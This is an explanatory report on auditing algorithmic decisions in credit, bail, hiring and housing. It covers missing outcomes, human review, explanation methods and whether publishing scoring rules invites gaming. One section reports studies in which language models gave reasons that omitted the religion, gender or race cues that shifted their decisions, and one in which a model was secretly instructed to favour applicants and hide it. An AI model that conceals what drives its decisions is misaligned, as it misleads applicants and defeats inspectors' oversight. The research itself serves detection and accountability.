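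In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) applied this idea to bail judges in a large American city, where defendants are assigned to judges more or less at random. They mostly extrapolated the trend from strict judges to lenient ones, and got similar results when they used ranges like those above.

The method works only if reviewers disagree. When a lender replaces its officers with one program and one threshold, it removes the variation that would have shown how many good payers it refuses. SafeRent's customers set different minimum scores, but applicants choose where to apply, so the tenants of lenient landlords may differ from those of strict ones in other ways.

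An operator can also run a randomised trial in which some officers see the software's advice and others don't. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) showing that such a trial can measure the difference between the two arrangements exactly, apart from chance, even though nobody knows how the refused applicants would have behaved. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants. Without the software, officers approve 700, of whom 630 repay. With it, they approve 750, of whom 670 repay. Both groups contain about the same number of good payers, so the officers with the software turned away about 40 fewer of them, whatever that number is. The calculation doesn't work for software deciding alone, because nobody has carried out its decisions, so there the trial again gives only a range, though a narrower one.

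Missing outcomes matter most for systems that nobody can understand. Ferreira writes in *Inscrutable processes* that outcomes are the only available measure of whether such a system works as it should. If he is right, an operator that uses such a system and has no outcomes for the people it refuses cannot check those refusals.

### When a human reviewer makes things worse

Many organisations let software recommend and a person decide, hoping the person will use knowledge the software lacks to catch its mistakes. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) uses a principal–agent model to work out when this hope is justified. The principal is the organisation, which sees the software's prediction and either acts on it or hands the case to the agent, a human reviewer. The reviewer sees the prediction and has additional information, but may weigh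 the possible mistakes differently from the organisation.

Suppose a bank gains 2 when a borrower repays and loses 3 when one defaults. It does best by lending to anyone with at least a 60% chance of repaying. But its loan officer gets blamed for defaults and never for refusals, so he lends only to borrowers with at least an 80% chance. He therefore turns away borrowers between 60% and 80% whom the bank would want to accept.

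The software gives each of 200 applicants a 75% chance of repaying. If the bank approves them all, 150 repay and 50 default, and the bank earns 150. If the officer interviews them first, the result depends on how much he learns.

| What the interviews reveal | Whom the officer approves | Bank earns |
|---|---|---|
| No interviews, bank approves everyone | All 200 | 150 |
| 100 applicants are at 95%, 100 at 55% | The 100 at 95% | 175 |
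| 100 applicants are at 85%, 100 at 65% | The 100 at 85% | 125 |

With the more revealing interviews, the officer refuses people the bank would also have refused if it had known what he knew. With the less revealing ones, he refuses 100 people at 65%, whom the bank would have wanted. Xu proves that, in general, handing over the decision is strictly better only if the reviewer's information could lead him to either decision and the organisation would agree with him in both cases. Unless the two have exactly the same priorities, or one of the reviewer's possible findings settles the matter completely, there are always some predictions at which a human in the loop makes decisions worse.

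Knowing more doesn't always make the officer more useful. If the software gives all 200 applicants an 85% chance of repaying and he learns nothing from the interviews, he approves everyone and the bank earns 250. If he learns that half are at 95% and half at 75%, he refuses those at 75% and the bank earns only 175. Xu also shows that giving a reviewer the most accurate software available can be worse than giving him none, since a mildly discouraging prediction may be enough to make a cautious reviewer refuse.

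Xu proposes deciding case by case whether to involve a person. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, does roughly this with reports of child maltreatment. If the software's risk score passes certain thresholds, the case goes forward automatically, and otherwise a social worker decides.

The model assumes that the organisation knows its reviewer's priorities and that the reviewer combines the evidence perfectly, which few people do. It also defines a good decision as one that suits the organisation, so a reviewer who sympathises with applicants and approves some whom the bank would refuse counts as misaligned.

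### Do reviewers catch wrong recommendations?

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people in the United States chose job candidates with the help of a simulated AI. In each round, they had four minutes to pick three of five candidates. Four candidates were qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was not. Without recommendations, or with balanced ones, participants favoured white and non-white candidates about equally. When the AI recommended only white candidates for a high-status job, participants picked a white majority about 90% of the time, and they picked a non-white majority about as often when it recommended only non-white candidates. Even participants who called the recommendations poor shifted towards them.

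The participants had little reason to resist the AI, though the result looks like a complete failure of human review. The four qualified CVs were about equally good, so nobody who followed the AI had to choose a worse candidate. The bias lay in the pattern of recommendations, and each participant saw only three rounds. They were in much the same position as the client who can't tell from her adviser's single recommendation of "plan B" whether he is biased. A recruiter who reviews one shortlist at a time wouldn't be much better placed.

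Reviewers also miss mistakes they could have found by checking a single case. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors the researchers had planted.

Law students did much better in a study of debt cases. When a company sues over a debt and the debtor doesn't respond, an American court can grant a default judgment after checking the paperwork. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) examined 188 such judgments from Los Angeles, where court attorneys spend about four minutes on a case, and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment altogether. They built an assistant that checks each legal requirement and highlights the passages it relied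 on in the original documents.

The team gave 66 law students training and up to ten minutes per case. Students with the assistant answered correctly about 5 percentage points more often and worked about a quarter faster. Accuracy rose from 78% to 88% on whether the company had proved the date of the last payment and sued in time. The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that unassisted students got right.

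The highlighted passages probably helped because the answers were in the file. A student who reads that the last payment was on 4 December 2022 can check the date on the cited page, but a recruiter who reads that a candidate is a 7 out of 10 has no page to check the score against. The study also had no group that received the same recommendations without citations, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the citations.

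*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, finds little sign that working judges over-rely on the scores. Judges often override them, and in one study the scores' influence faded over time. In the first randomised field trial, with 1,891 cases, judges followed the recommendation 70% of the time, but their rates of wrong decisions did not differ significantly from those of judges who saw no recommendation.

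A judge who agrees with the software 70% of the time may have agreed with it nearly as often before seeing its recommendations, so the agreement rate is weak evidence of how much the software influences the judge. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation, and found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 40% in marginal cases. The wording of the advice can therefore matter a lot when the evidence is evenly balanced.

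An override also doesn't show that the judge has caught a mistake. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, meaning that more of the defendants they released missed court or were arrested again than if the algorithm had picked the same number to release. Nearly 70% would have done better by overriding at random. The 10% of judges who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as the others did, and for similar-looking defendants, so an operator couldn't have identified them by counting overrides.

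The better judges seem to have used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of whether someone will miss court. This fits Xu's model fairly well, because private information helped only the judges who knew how to use it.

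Operators can improve review without knowing in advance who is good at it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reviewers on cases where the software is known to be wrong, telling them clearly that they may override it, and not penalizing them when overriding slows them down. An operator could also slip wrong recommendations into ordinary work, as Biro's team did with the messages, and measure how many its reviewers catch. None of this would have helped Louis, since the management company told her it could not override the score.

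### Explanations computed afterwards

If reviewers can't judge a score alone, an operator may give them an explanation of it. For complex models, the explanation usually comes from a separate program that analyzes the model from outside. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, makes many slightly altered copies of an applicant's file, runs them through the model, and fits a simple points formula to the results. The formula describes how the model scores files similar to that applicant's. SHAP, introduced in 2017, compares the applicant's score with that of another person or group and divides the difference among the features. It changes the features one at a time from the comparison's values to the applicant's, repeats this in every possible order, and averages how much the score moves with each feature.

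Both methods involve choices, and different choices can give different explanations of the same decision. Suppose a scoring system deducts 30 points from anyone who has missed a payment and lives in a certain district, but deducts nothing if only one of these is true. An applicant who meets both conditions loses 30 points and asks why.

| Person she is compared with | Points due to missed payment | Points due to district |
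|---|---|---|
| No missed payment, lives elsewhere | −15 | −15 |
| No missed payment, same district | −30 | 0 |
| Missed payment, lives elsewhere | 0 | −30 |

Each row is a correct calculation. A lender that wants to avoid discussing districts can compare her with her neighbours and truthfully tell her that the missed payment accounts for the whole shortfall. She would have no reason to suspect that the same missed payment would not have counted against her if she lived across town.

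An operator can also manipulate explanations. LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial files, which often look different from real ones. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that detected the artificial files. Such a model could decide real cases by race but use a harmless feature on the artificial ones, so that the explanation pointed to the harmless feature. In 2022 Sebastian Bordt and colleagues argued that an operator hardly needs such tricks, because when the party supplying an explanation and the party receiving it have opposing interests, the ordinary freedom to choose a method, its settings and a comparison is enough to produce a convenient answer.

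Honest explanations can mislead as well. Worledge and colleagues cite several experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations, perhaps because people find any reason reassuring. Explanations that point to evidence the reader can check have done better, so their assistant highlights passages in the file instead of describing its own reasoning.

### How much can an interested party convey?

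A regulator could ask the operator how well its system works. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 why the answer becomes less informative as the two sides' interests diverge.

Suppose the seriousness of a system's errors is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and only the operator knows it. The regulator wants restrictions that match the seriousness, while the operator wants them 10 points lighter. Each is worse off the further the restrictions are from what it wants. If the regulator believed the operator's exact figures, the operator would report 10 points too few. The regulator would start adding 10, the operator would then subtract more, and before long the regulator could learn nothing from the figures.

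A vaguer answer can still be honest. Suppose the operator says only "minor" or "serious", and both sides understand "minor" to mean anything up to 70. The regulator then sets restrictions at the middle of the reported range, which is 35 for "minor" and 85 for "serious". An operator whose true figure is 70 would like restrictions of 60, exactly halfway between the two, so it has no preference between the answers. With a lower figure it prefers "minor", and with a higher one it prefers "serious", so it never gains by lying.

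If the operator wants restrictions *b* points lighter, the dividing line in this two-word language is at

50 + 2*b*.

When *b* is 5, the line is at 60, and a third word could also work. When *b* is 10, at most two words can work. As *b* grows, "minor" covers more of the scale. When *b* is 25, the line reaches 100, so the operator says "minor" whatever the truth is, and the regulator learns nothing by asking.

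The result applies to statements that the speaker loses nothing by making and that nobody can check. The lender's explanation about the missed payment is slightly better because it was true. But an applicant or regulator who knows that the lender could choose among several true explanations should treat this one much like the word "minor". The obvious remedy is to remove that choice, for instance by fixing the method and the comparison before anyone knows the results, or by having someone else run the calculation.

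### Reasons that a language model writes

A language model can write out its reasoning before it gives a decision, such as rejecting a job candidate. A recruiter or inspector can use this text to check the decision only if it mentions the factors that changed the outcome.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mention the features that affect their decisions. The models decided whether to interview job applicants, approve loans and admit students. Another model read a few of the applications and suggested features that might matter, such as gender or the formality of the writing. The researchers then made two versions of each application that differed in one feature, and looked for features that shifted the decisions overall. They counted a feature as unmentioned if the model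 cited it as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

In one example, a single sentence about an applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision on a loan. The model explained the rejection by writing that the applicant's debts were too high for his income, and the approval by writing that his good credit outweighed the same debts. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

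The low figure slightly exaggerates how often the model failed to mention religion when it affected the decision. Any change of wording can change the decision on a borderline application, so some decisions probably flipped for reasons unrelated to religion, and the model was right not to mention religion in those cases. The 3.7-point difference doesn't have this problem, because accidental flips should go in both directions about equally often.

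In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women, usually without mentioning this in their responses, and five favoured candidates with names or affiliations associated with Black people, mostly by 3 to 5 percentage points. Two Gemma models gave more loans to people who wrote formally. But the models openly discussed many other influential factors, such as international experience. Disclosure also varied greatly between models. GPT-4.1 mentioned one race-related feature in 6% of its ordinary responses and Grok 4.1 Fast in 67.5%, sometimes to say that it was irrelevant. Training a model to reason at length did not seem to help, since a reasoning model and a related model without that training had the same number of unmentioned biases on the loan task.

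Results from one task may not carry over to another. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) gave mortgage applications to Gemma 3 12B, one of the same seven models, and found no significant difference between applications with typically Black names and those with typically white names. An operator would have to test the model on its own task, with its own instructions.

The written reasoning can still help explain a model's decisions. *Thought Branches* (2025) compared a model's reasoning about the same CVs when the candidate appeared to be a Black woman and when he appeared to be a white man. It grouped the sentences into 16 kinds, such as remarks that the candidate was overqualified, and used regression to estimate how much of the difference in decisions came from differences in which kinds appeared. The average estimate was 77.5%, although the link was statistically significant for only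 five of the eight CVs.

The candidate's apparent identity seems to have changed which arguments the model made, and those arguments then changed the decision. Each argument could look sensible by itself. An inspector who read that a candidate was overqualified might check the CV and agree, without knowing that the model would have been less likely to raise the point about someone else. She would have to compare many pairs of files to find that out, because reading the reasoning more carefully would not be enough.

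Arcuschin and colleagues' method can do this automatically. When they secretly instructed a model to favour certain applicants and conceal it, the method detected 34 of 40 such biases. But it can find only features that a person or model has proposed for testing, and it doesn't show whether a feature ought to count. Gemma 3 27B, for example, approved applicants with good English 4.8 percentage points more often. A lender might want to know whether such applicants repay their loans more reliably, but it has repayment records only for those it approved.

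## Would publishing the rule let people game it?

Operators struggle to check their own systems, and publishing the decision rule would let applicants, journalists and outside experts help. Operators who refuse usually say that competitors would copy the rule and that applicants would game it, changing their data to get a better decision without becoming better qualified.

### The operators' case

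People respond to rules that determine what they get. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, collect examples from other researchers. After one census added a question about flat-screen televisions, people under-reported owning them by 16% in a follow-up survey, apparently to look poorer. In Colombia, local officials learned the formula for deciding who qualified for a welfare programme, and the manipulation that followed amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget. In Kenya and Tanzania, people said that qualifying for bigger loans was one of their main reasons for saving in digital accounts.

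Gaming can hurt honest applicants as well as the operator. If bad payers learn to look like good ones, a lender can't tell them apart, so it has to charge everybody more or lend to fewer people. It could drop the inputs that are easy to fake, but some of those may have helped it identify safe borrowers who have no credit history.

The trade-secret argument is that requiring developers to publish their weights would give them less reason to improve them. A developer may spend years collecting repayment records and working out which facts predict default, and a competitor could copy the published weights for free.

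This second argument is much stronger for some parts of a rule than for others. A competitor of SafeRent would gain little from learning that one landlord required a score of 443, but a lot from learning the weights. The argument is also weaker against showing the rule to an inspector who must keep it confidential, because it is about disclosure to competitors. Courts have to decide how far it limits what applicants may learn.

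The argument that people would game a published rule goes further, because it applies to thresholds as well as weights, and because the people who would misuse the information are the ones who want it.

### Applicants who can move two points

Computer scientists study gaming under the name *strategic classification*, which Moritz Hardt and colleagues introduced in 2016. A person has features *x*, such as her income and number of credit cards, and can change them to *x′* at a cost *c*(*x*, *x′*). She makes the change if she would gain more from a better decision than the change costs her. The operator chooses its rule knowing that she will respond this way.

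Suppose applicants' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and those at 5 or above are qualified. Changing a score by 1 point takes 1 unit of effort, and acceptance is worth 2 units of effort to each applicant, so anyone will change her score by up to 2 points to be accepted. Doing so doesn't affect whether she is qualified.

If the operator publishes a threshold of 5, everyone between 3 and 5 moves up to 5 and gets in. These people are unqualified and make up 20% of applicants, so the operators' fear is justified. If the operator publishes a threshold of 7 instead, qualified people between 5 and 7 move up to 7, nobody below 5 can reach it, and the rule sorts everyone correctly. However, those qualified people have to move up by an average of 1 point, which would be unnecessary if nobody gamed.

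Now suppose the operator keeps the threshold of 7 secret and people believe it is 6. Those between 4 and 6 move up to 6, and those between 6 and 7 stay where they are because they think they already pass. The operator refuses both groups, including every qualified person between 5 and 7, for an error rate of 20%.

| Threshold | What applicants believe | Who gets the wrong decision | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
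| 5, published | 5 | Unqualified people from 3 to 5 get in | 20% |
| 5, secret | Nothing, so nobody moves | Nobody | 0% |
| 5, secret | 6 | Unqualified people from 4 to 5 get in | 10% |
| 7, published | 7 | Nobody | 0% |
| 7, secret | 6 | Qualified people from 5 to 7 are refused | 20% |
| 7, secret | 8 | Qualified people from 5 to 6 are refused | 10% |

The second row shows the outcome operators hope for. If secrecy stops people from trying to game the rule, it is better than any published rule, because it produces no errors and nobody spends effort on moving. The other secret rows show what happens when people guess. Applicants do guess, using friends' results, online advice and organised efforts such as a German campaign that collected data from the public to reconstruct the SCHUFA credit score.

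### The price of opacity

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies an operator that uses a rule designed to withstand gaming, such as the threshold of 7, and keeps it secret as an extra precaution. The paper defines the *price of opacity* as the rule's error rate when people respond to their own estimate of the rule, minus its error rate when they know the rule. In the example, where the threshold is 7 but people believe it is 6, the price of opacity is 20 percentage points.

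Secrecy can also reduce errors. Suppose a rule has a threshold of 5 and was not designed to withstand gaming. Its error rate is 20% when the threshold is published, but 10% when it is secret and people believe it is 6.

Even a slight underestimate of the threshold can lead to many qualified people being refused. If everyone in the example believes the threshold is 6.9, they are wrong about only the 1% of scores between 6.9 and 7. But the people who move stop at 6.9, so the operator still refuses all the qualified people between 5 and 7. Ghalme and colleagues call the group whose results change in this way the *enlargement set*, because a small disagreement about the rule leads to a large difference in who is accepted. Overestimates do much less damage. If everyone believes the threshold is 7.1, the only qualified people refused are those between 5 and 5.1.

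Everyone in the enlargement set would be accepted if the rule were public but is refused when it is secret. Therefore, nobody is accepted under a secret rule who would be refused if the same rule were public. Secrecy can prevent wrongful acceptances but can also cause wrongful refusals.

This leads to the paper's main condition. Secrecy is certain to increase errors if

share of people in the enlargement set > 2 × error rate of the public rule.

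Suppose a public rule gets 6% of decisions wrong and secrecy would change the results of 15% of applicants. At most 6 of those 15 points can be errors that secrecy corrects. The other 9 or more are correct decisions that it makes wrong, so the error rate rises by at least 3 points. If secrecy changed the results of only 10% of applicants, the condition would not hold and the error rate could rise or fall.

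The researchers then simulated applicants who learn the rule from past decisions. In a test with 5,000 data points on a bell curve, where the top half were qualified, the price of opacity was about 50 points when each applicant had seen a few decisions. It settled at about 30 points once they had seen 100 decisions, although they could already estimate the rule very accurately after about 30 decisions.

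They also used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American site where people lend to each other. The simulated applicants could change six features, including the amount they asked for and how much of their card limit they used. Keeping the rule secret raised the error rate by about 9 points when applicants had seen few decisions, and still by about 4 points when they had seen 4,096. With few examples, the secret rule refused roughly half of the good applicants it would have approved if they had known the rule.

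These results probably exaggerate the harm from secrecy somewhat. In the main simulations, people stop exactly at the threshold they expect, but a real applicant who is unsure might aim higher to be safe. In the example, people who believed the threshold was 6.9 and aimed half a point above it would mostly get in. The Prosper figures also measure agreement with the site's own risk scores, not whether borrowers repaid. And the harm is defined by comparing a rule kept secret with the same rule published, so it does little to help an operator judge whether its best secret rule would beat its best public one.

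### When the rule keeps changing

Operators that rely on secrecy often update their rules to stay ahead of applicants, but people who can't see the current rule respond to old ones. For example, a university might publish last year's cut-off score but not this year's, leaving applicants to aim for the old one.

*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models applicants who arrive one at a time and respond to a weighted average of past rules. Each rule counts γ times as much as the next one, where γ is between 0 and 1. The decision-maker tries to learn the right rule while making as few mistakes as possible. Hiding the current rule can multiply the decision-maker's worst-case number of mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), which is ten if γ is 0.9.

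Suppose a college has long admitted applicants who volunteered but now admits those with a language certificate instead, and each applicant has time to do only one of the two. If γ is 0.9, the new rule will outweigh the old one only after seven years of use. Until then, qualified applicants will keep volunteering and the college will keep rejecting them, although it has already found the right rule.

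Secrecy can also multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by the number of different people who could make their files look the same. If applicants know the rule and see that nothing they can do will get them accepted, they have no reason to change their files, so the decision-maker sees the true files and can learn from a wrongful refusal. If the rule is secret, applicants may change their files based on a guess. The decision-maker then finds out that it refused a qualified person, but not what her original file looked like.

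Both results describe the worst case, in which applicants arrive in the least favorable order, and assume that some rule would sort everyone correctly. The model also assumes that the decision-maker learns after every decision whether the applicant was qualified, even if it refused her. Lenders and landlords don't learn this about people they refuse, so they might take even longer to notice that secrecy was causing wrongful refusals. An operator that never changes its rule, however, avoids the problem of outdated guesses.

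### Publishing only part of the rule

An operator can also partly disclose its rule. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) models an operator that announces several possible rules and uses one of them. Applicants in the model are cautious and change their data only if the change guarantees acceptance under every announced rule. The paper calls the set of data that would pass all the rules the *area of positivity*. Adding a rule can shrink this area but never enlarge it.

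For example, an employer announces that it will test either mathematics or writing, without saying which, and that the pass mark for each is 7. Applicants can raise their marks by 2 points in total. Someone with 6 in mathematics and 8 in writing studies mathematics and is certain to pass. Someone with 6 in mathematics and 3 in writing would also study mathematics if she knew it was the subject, but she can't reach 7 in both, so she doesn't try. If the employer wants people who are good at both, the vagueness helps by discouraging applicants who can't reach the pass mark in both.

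Hikri and Rosenfeld trained a system to choose the rule and the list together. On artificial data that no single straight line could separate, a rule that did not account for gaming got 62.9% of decisions right, and a fully published rule designed to withstand gaming got 88.4%. Accuracy rose to 94.5% with two possible rules on the list and to 99.2% with three. The system still used a simple linear rule, but the other rules on the list discouraged the applicants it would have misclassified.

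More vagueness wasn't always better. In a second artificial test, the average burden qualified people had to bear to be sure of acceptance fell at first as the list grew, then rose moderately. In a test with American census data, the system published a range for each weight, and the researchers limited how wide the ranges could be. Accuracy improved as they relaxed the limit, then levelled off, after which the system didn't use all the vagueness it was allowed.

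When the researchers trained a rule for full disclosure and then published only ranges for its weights, the rule's accuracy quickly dropped to 50%. An operator that builds a rule first and decides later how little to reveal may therefore be harming itself.

Hiding only the threshold helps much less than hiding the weights. Suppose the operator in the earlier example uses a threshold of 5 but announces only that it is between 5 and 7. Cautious people will aim for 7. Those below 5 can't reach it, so they stay put and are refused, while those between 5 and 7 move up to it and are accepted. Everyone gets the right decision, just as with a published threshold of 7, and the same people make the same moves, although this time they would have been accepted without moving.

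All the applicants in these tests were simulated, and the results depend heavily on how cautious they were. An applicant willing to gamble might raise her score from 4 to 5, hoping that the real threshold was at the bottom of the range, and she would get in. Hikri and Rosenfeld suggest that regulators could limit the number of rules on the list, the width of the ranges, or how far the alternatives may differ from the real rule. Such limits would matter because the operator chooses how vague to be. In the model it aims for accuracy, but a real operator may have other aims.

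### Learning the rule from friends

Secrecy leaves some people knowing more about the rule than others. Ghalme and colleagues used the social network on Prosper to simulate what users would learn from the results of their contacts and their contacts' contacts. One user would have been approved on her true details, but lenders had turned down all but one of her contacts. She drew the wrong conclusion about the rule, changed her details and was refused. Another user could have reached the threshold by changing her details, but she had few contacts and wrongly concluded that the change wasn't worth making.

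*Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues, 2021) analyses this problem for whole groups. In its model, people see the features and scores of others in their group and estimate the rule from them. They can learn only about features that vary within the group. If none of a woman's friends has ever had a mortgage, their scores can't show her how much a mortgage counts, so she puts her effort into the features she does understand.

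In this model, effort can improve people's actual qualifications, so the question is which groups improve. A benevolent operator picks the rule that produces the largest total improvement, which may not be the most accurate rule. Suppose quality depends on three features with weights of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. One group understands only the first and third features, and the other understands only the second and third. Using the true weights produces a total improvement of 1.11. Weighting all three features equally, with the weights scaled to the same overall size, produces 1.15 because both groups can act on the third feature.

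If changing features takes the same effort for both groups, neither gets worse, but one may improve much more than the other. If the kind of effort differs between the groups, one can end up worse than before. For instance, people who take extra shifts because income seems to matter may fall behind on a course that matters more. The paper proves that this can happen even when the operator maximises total improvement. When everyone knows the rule and it is the most accurate one, every group improves.

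The researchers ran the model on Taiwanese credit records and American census data. In the credit data, the gap in improvement was 0.34 between people aged up to 25 and older people, but only 0.05 between those with and without higher education. In the census data, it was 0.66 between people from Western countries and everyone else. The data did not include who knew whom, so the researchers assumed that people of similar age, education or origin learn from each other, and that each group understands only the five main patterns in its own data. The figures therefore show how unequal the results could be if information spreads this way, and surveys would be needed to check whether it does.

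### Gaming or getting better?

The threshold example assumed that moving never made anyone better qualified. When it does, the same behaviour is beneficial. If the operator publishes a threshold of 5, and people between 3 and 5 reach it by learning what the job requires, then 20% of applicants become qualified and the operator makes no mistakes.

*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025), a survey of the field, describes the difference in terms of causes. Changing a causal feature also changes the outcome the operator cares about, while proxies are only correlated with that outcome. Paying off old debts makes a borrower safer, but opening extra credit cards to raise her score does not. A student can improve her class rank by studying or by moving to a weaker school.

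An operator that published a rule using only causal features would have little reason to worry about gaming, provided that people couldn't lie about those features. But the operator often can't tell from past records which features are causal. People with many credit cards may repay more often, for example, but the records would show this pattern whether the cards make people reliable or banks give more cards to reliable people. As Podimata reports, John Miller and colleagues showed in 2020 that designing a rule that rewards improvement and discourages gaming amounts to working out what causes what.

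So when an operator objects that people would game its rule, it may be admitting that the rule relies on proxies. Using proxies can be reasonable, since a lender may have nothing better for someone who has never borrowed. But an operator that makes this objection should be able to name the features it thinks people would fake.

Most of the data that SafeRent uses, such as eviction records, would be hard to fake. If Mary Louis had known the weights, she could have paid off some card debt, which might have made her a safer tenant. Anyone can change the wording of a CV in seconds, but secrecy gives little protection there, since the CVs that ChatGPT wrote for Privacy International scored higher without anyone knowing the weights.

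### Paying Kenyans to act rich

The best direct evidence on gaming is an experiment Björkegren and colleagues ran in Kenya with 1,557 smartphone owners. Lenders there use apps that score people by how they use their phones. The researchers built a similar app that recorded data such as the number and timing of calls and texts, but not their content. It paid people small sums instead of offering loans.

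The researchers first measured how easily people could change each habit. In some weeks the app paid participants for a single behaviour, such as 3 shillings for every text they sent. Texts were much easier to change than calls, and outgoing messages were easier to change than incoming ones. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th, so a public rule would favour people who are better at gaming it.

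In other weeks the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to anyone it classified as, for instance, a high earner. A standard rule, fitted to ordinary phone use, added 0.625 US cents for each outgoing call and took off 0.395 cents for each outgoing text. The researchers estimated how far people would go by dividing the payment for a behaviour by a measure of its cost:

- calls: 0.625 / 0.591, or about 1 extra call
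- texts: 0.395 / 0.035, or about 11 fewer texts

The texts would therefore soon stop indicating anything about income. The researchers instead proposed a "strategy-robust" rule, with weights set to predict well after people have responded to it. This rule cut the penalty for texts from 0.395 to 0.107 cents but reduced the payment for calls only slightly, to 0.542.

Some participants saw only the goal, while others saw the full rule and a calculator that showed what each change would earn. The table shows the typical error in dollars across three targets (income, intelligence and overall phone activity).

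| | Rule secret | Rule shown |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $4.00 | $4.93 |
| Strategy-robust rule | $3.80 | $4.31 |

Showing people the standard rule increased its error by 23%. If an operator switched from a secret standard rule to a public robust one, error would rise by only 8%, from $4.00 to $4.31. Björkegren and colleagues treat this as an upper limit on how much transparency would increase error in their setting.

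The 8% seems to slightly understate how much publishing the rule increases the error, because the robust rule also did better than the standard one when both were secret. An operator that could keep its rule secret would use the robust rule, at $3.80, and publishing it would then increase the error by 13%. The difference between the two secret rules may be due to chance, since each figure rests on between 216 and 252 weeks of one person's data.

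Even the secret rules predicted income and intelligence poorly. Using three phone habits, the standard method explained under 2% of the variation in income and under 1% of that in intelligence, though it explained 62% of that in phone activity. A lender with a more accurate rule would have more to lose by publishing it. Participants also had only a week for each challenge, although the researchers told them beforehand about ways to change their behaviour. Borrowers with years to practise might find better tricks.

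People who didn't know the rule seem to have guessed badly. When asked to act like high earners, they made fewer calls and sent more texts, the opposite of what the rule rewarded, while those who saw the rule shifted toward what it rewarded. None of these changes was clearly larger than chance would produce, but they fit the idea that hiding the rule makes people's responses less predictable without stopping them from responding.

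These figures come from the 2020 version of the study. The researchers have since revised it as *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023) and *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), so the final estimates may differ.

### Whose interests does secrecy serve?

So far we have assumed that the operator wants only to make accurate decisions. Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg drop that assumption in a 2019 law review article, *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*. They argue that gaming is a real threat in fewer situations than operators suggest. The threat depends on how closely the rule's proxies follow what the operator wants to know, how easily people can change them, and whether the changes lead to wrong decisions. If a proxy is hard to change, or if changing it makes people better qualified, disclosure does little harm.

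They add that operators can behave strategically too. An operator chooses which errors to tolerate, and secrecy hides that choice. A lender may set its threshold so high that it turns away many good payers, because only the defaults show up in its accounts. This would suit the lender but not the applicants, and perhaps not the public. The lender could then cite the risk of gaming as a respectable reason not to discuss the threshold.

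Cofone and Strandburg therefore propose looking at a system's error profile, which is how often it errs, in which direction, and for which groups. If the errors fall mostly on decision subjects, or much more on some groups than others, the presumption should favour disclosure, and the operator would have to justify secrecy.

Fraud detection is a good test case because secrecy is easiest to defend there. Suppose a bank holds any payment above £5,000 to a new account. A thief who knew this would send £4,999, and the bank would let the theft go through. Payment size is only a weak sign of fraud, and the thief loses almost nothing by lowering it. The thief also lacks an applicant's claim to fair treatment, and the victims are the bank's own customers.

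But the error profile of a fraud system nearly always looks lopsided. Suppose 100 of 100,000 payments are fraudulent, and the bank holds 1,000 payments, including 80 of the fraudulent ones. It has wrongly held 920 payments and missed 20 thefts. Any search for something rare produces figures like these, so counting errors alone, without weighing the harm each one does, would create a presumption against almost every fraud system. If a wrongly held payment takes a customer ten minutes on the phone to resolve and a missed theft costs her her savings, the bank can easily justify its choice, but it would have a much weaker case if it froze people's accounts for a month.

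Comparing groups of customers reveals more. If customers who send money to relatives abroad make 10% of the honest payments but suffer 60% of the wrongful holds, the need to hide the £5,000 limit from thieves doesn't explain the difference. The bank could publish those two percentages without helping anyone evade its checks, and let an inspector examine the triggers in private. The presumption can therefore lead to some disclosure even where publishing the whole rule would be a mistake.

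The test is harder to use on lenders and landlords, because they rarely know how many of the people they refused would have paid. An operator might avoid the presumption by not measuring its wrongful refusals. It would make sense to require operators that want secrecy to produce the error profile, or at least a range for it, instead of leaving applicants to prove that the errors are lopsided. Refusal rates can be compared across groups without repayment records, but only with a record of who belongs to which group, which an operator may not have.

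## What did publishing a credit score in full reveal?

SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, used to defend its secrecy partly by arguing that people could manipulate a score they understood. In March 2026 it published the formula for a new score, and it now gives people tips on raising their scores, according to taz's *Miete, Kredite und Handyverträge*. The change makes it possible to see how much of its information advantage a developer loses by publishing its inputs and weights.

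SCHUFA is a private company that holds data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in Germany. It answers about 350,000 inquiries a day from banks, phone companies, online shops and other businesses that want to know how likely someone is to pay.

### The scores it replaces

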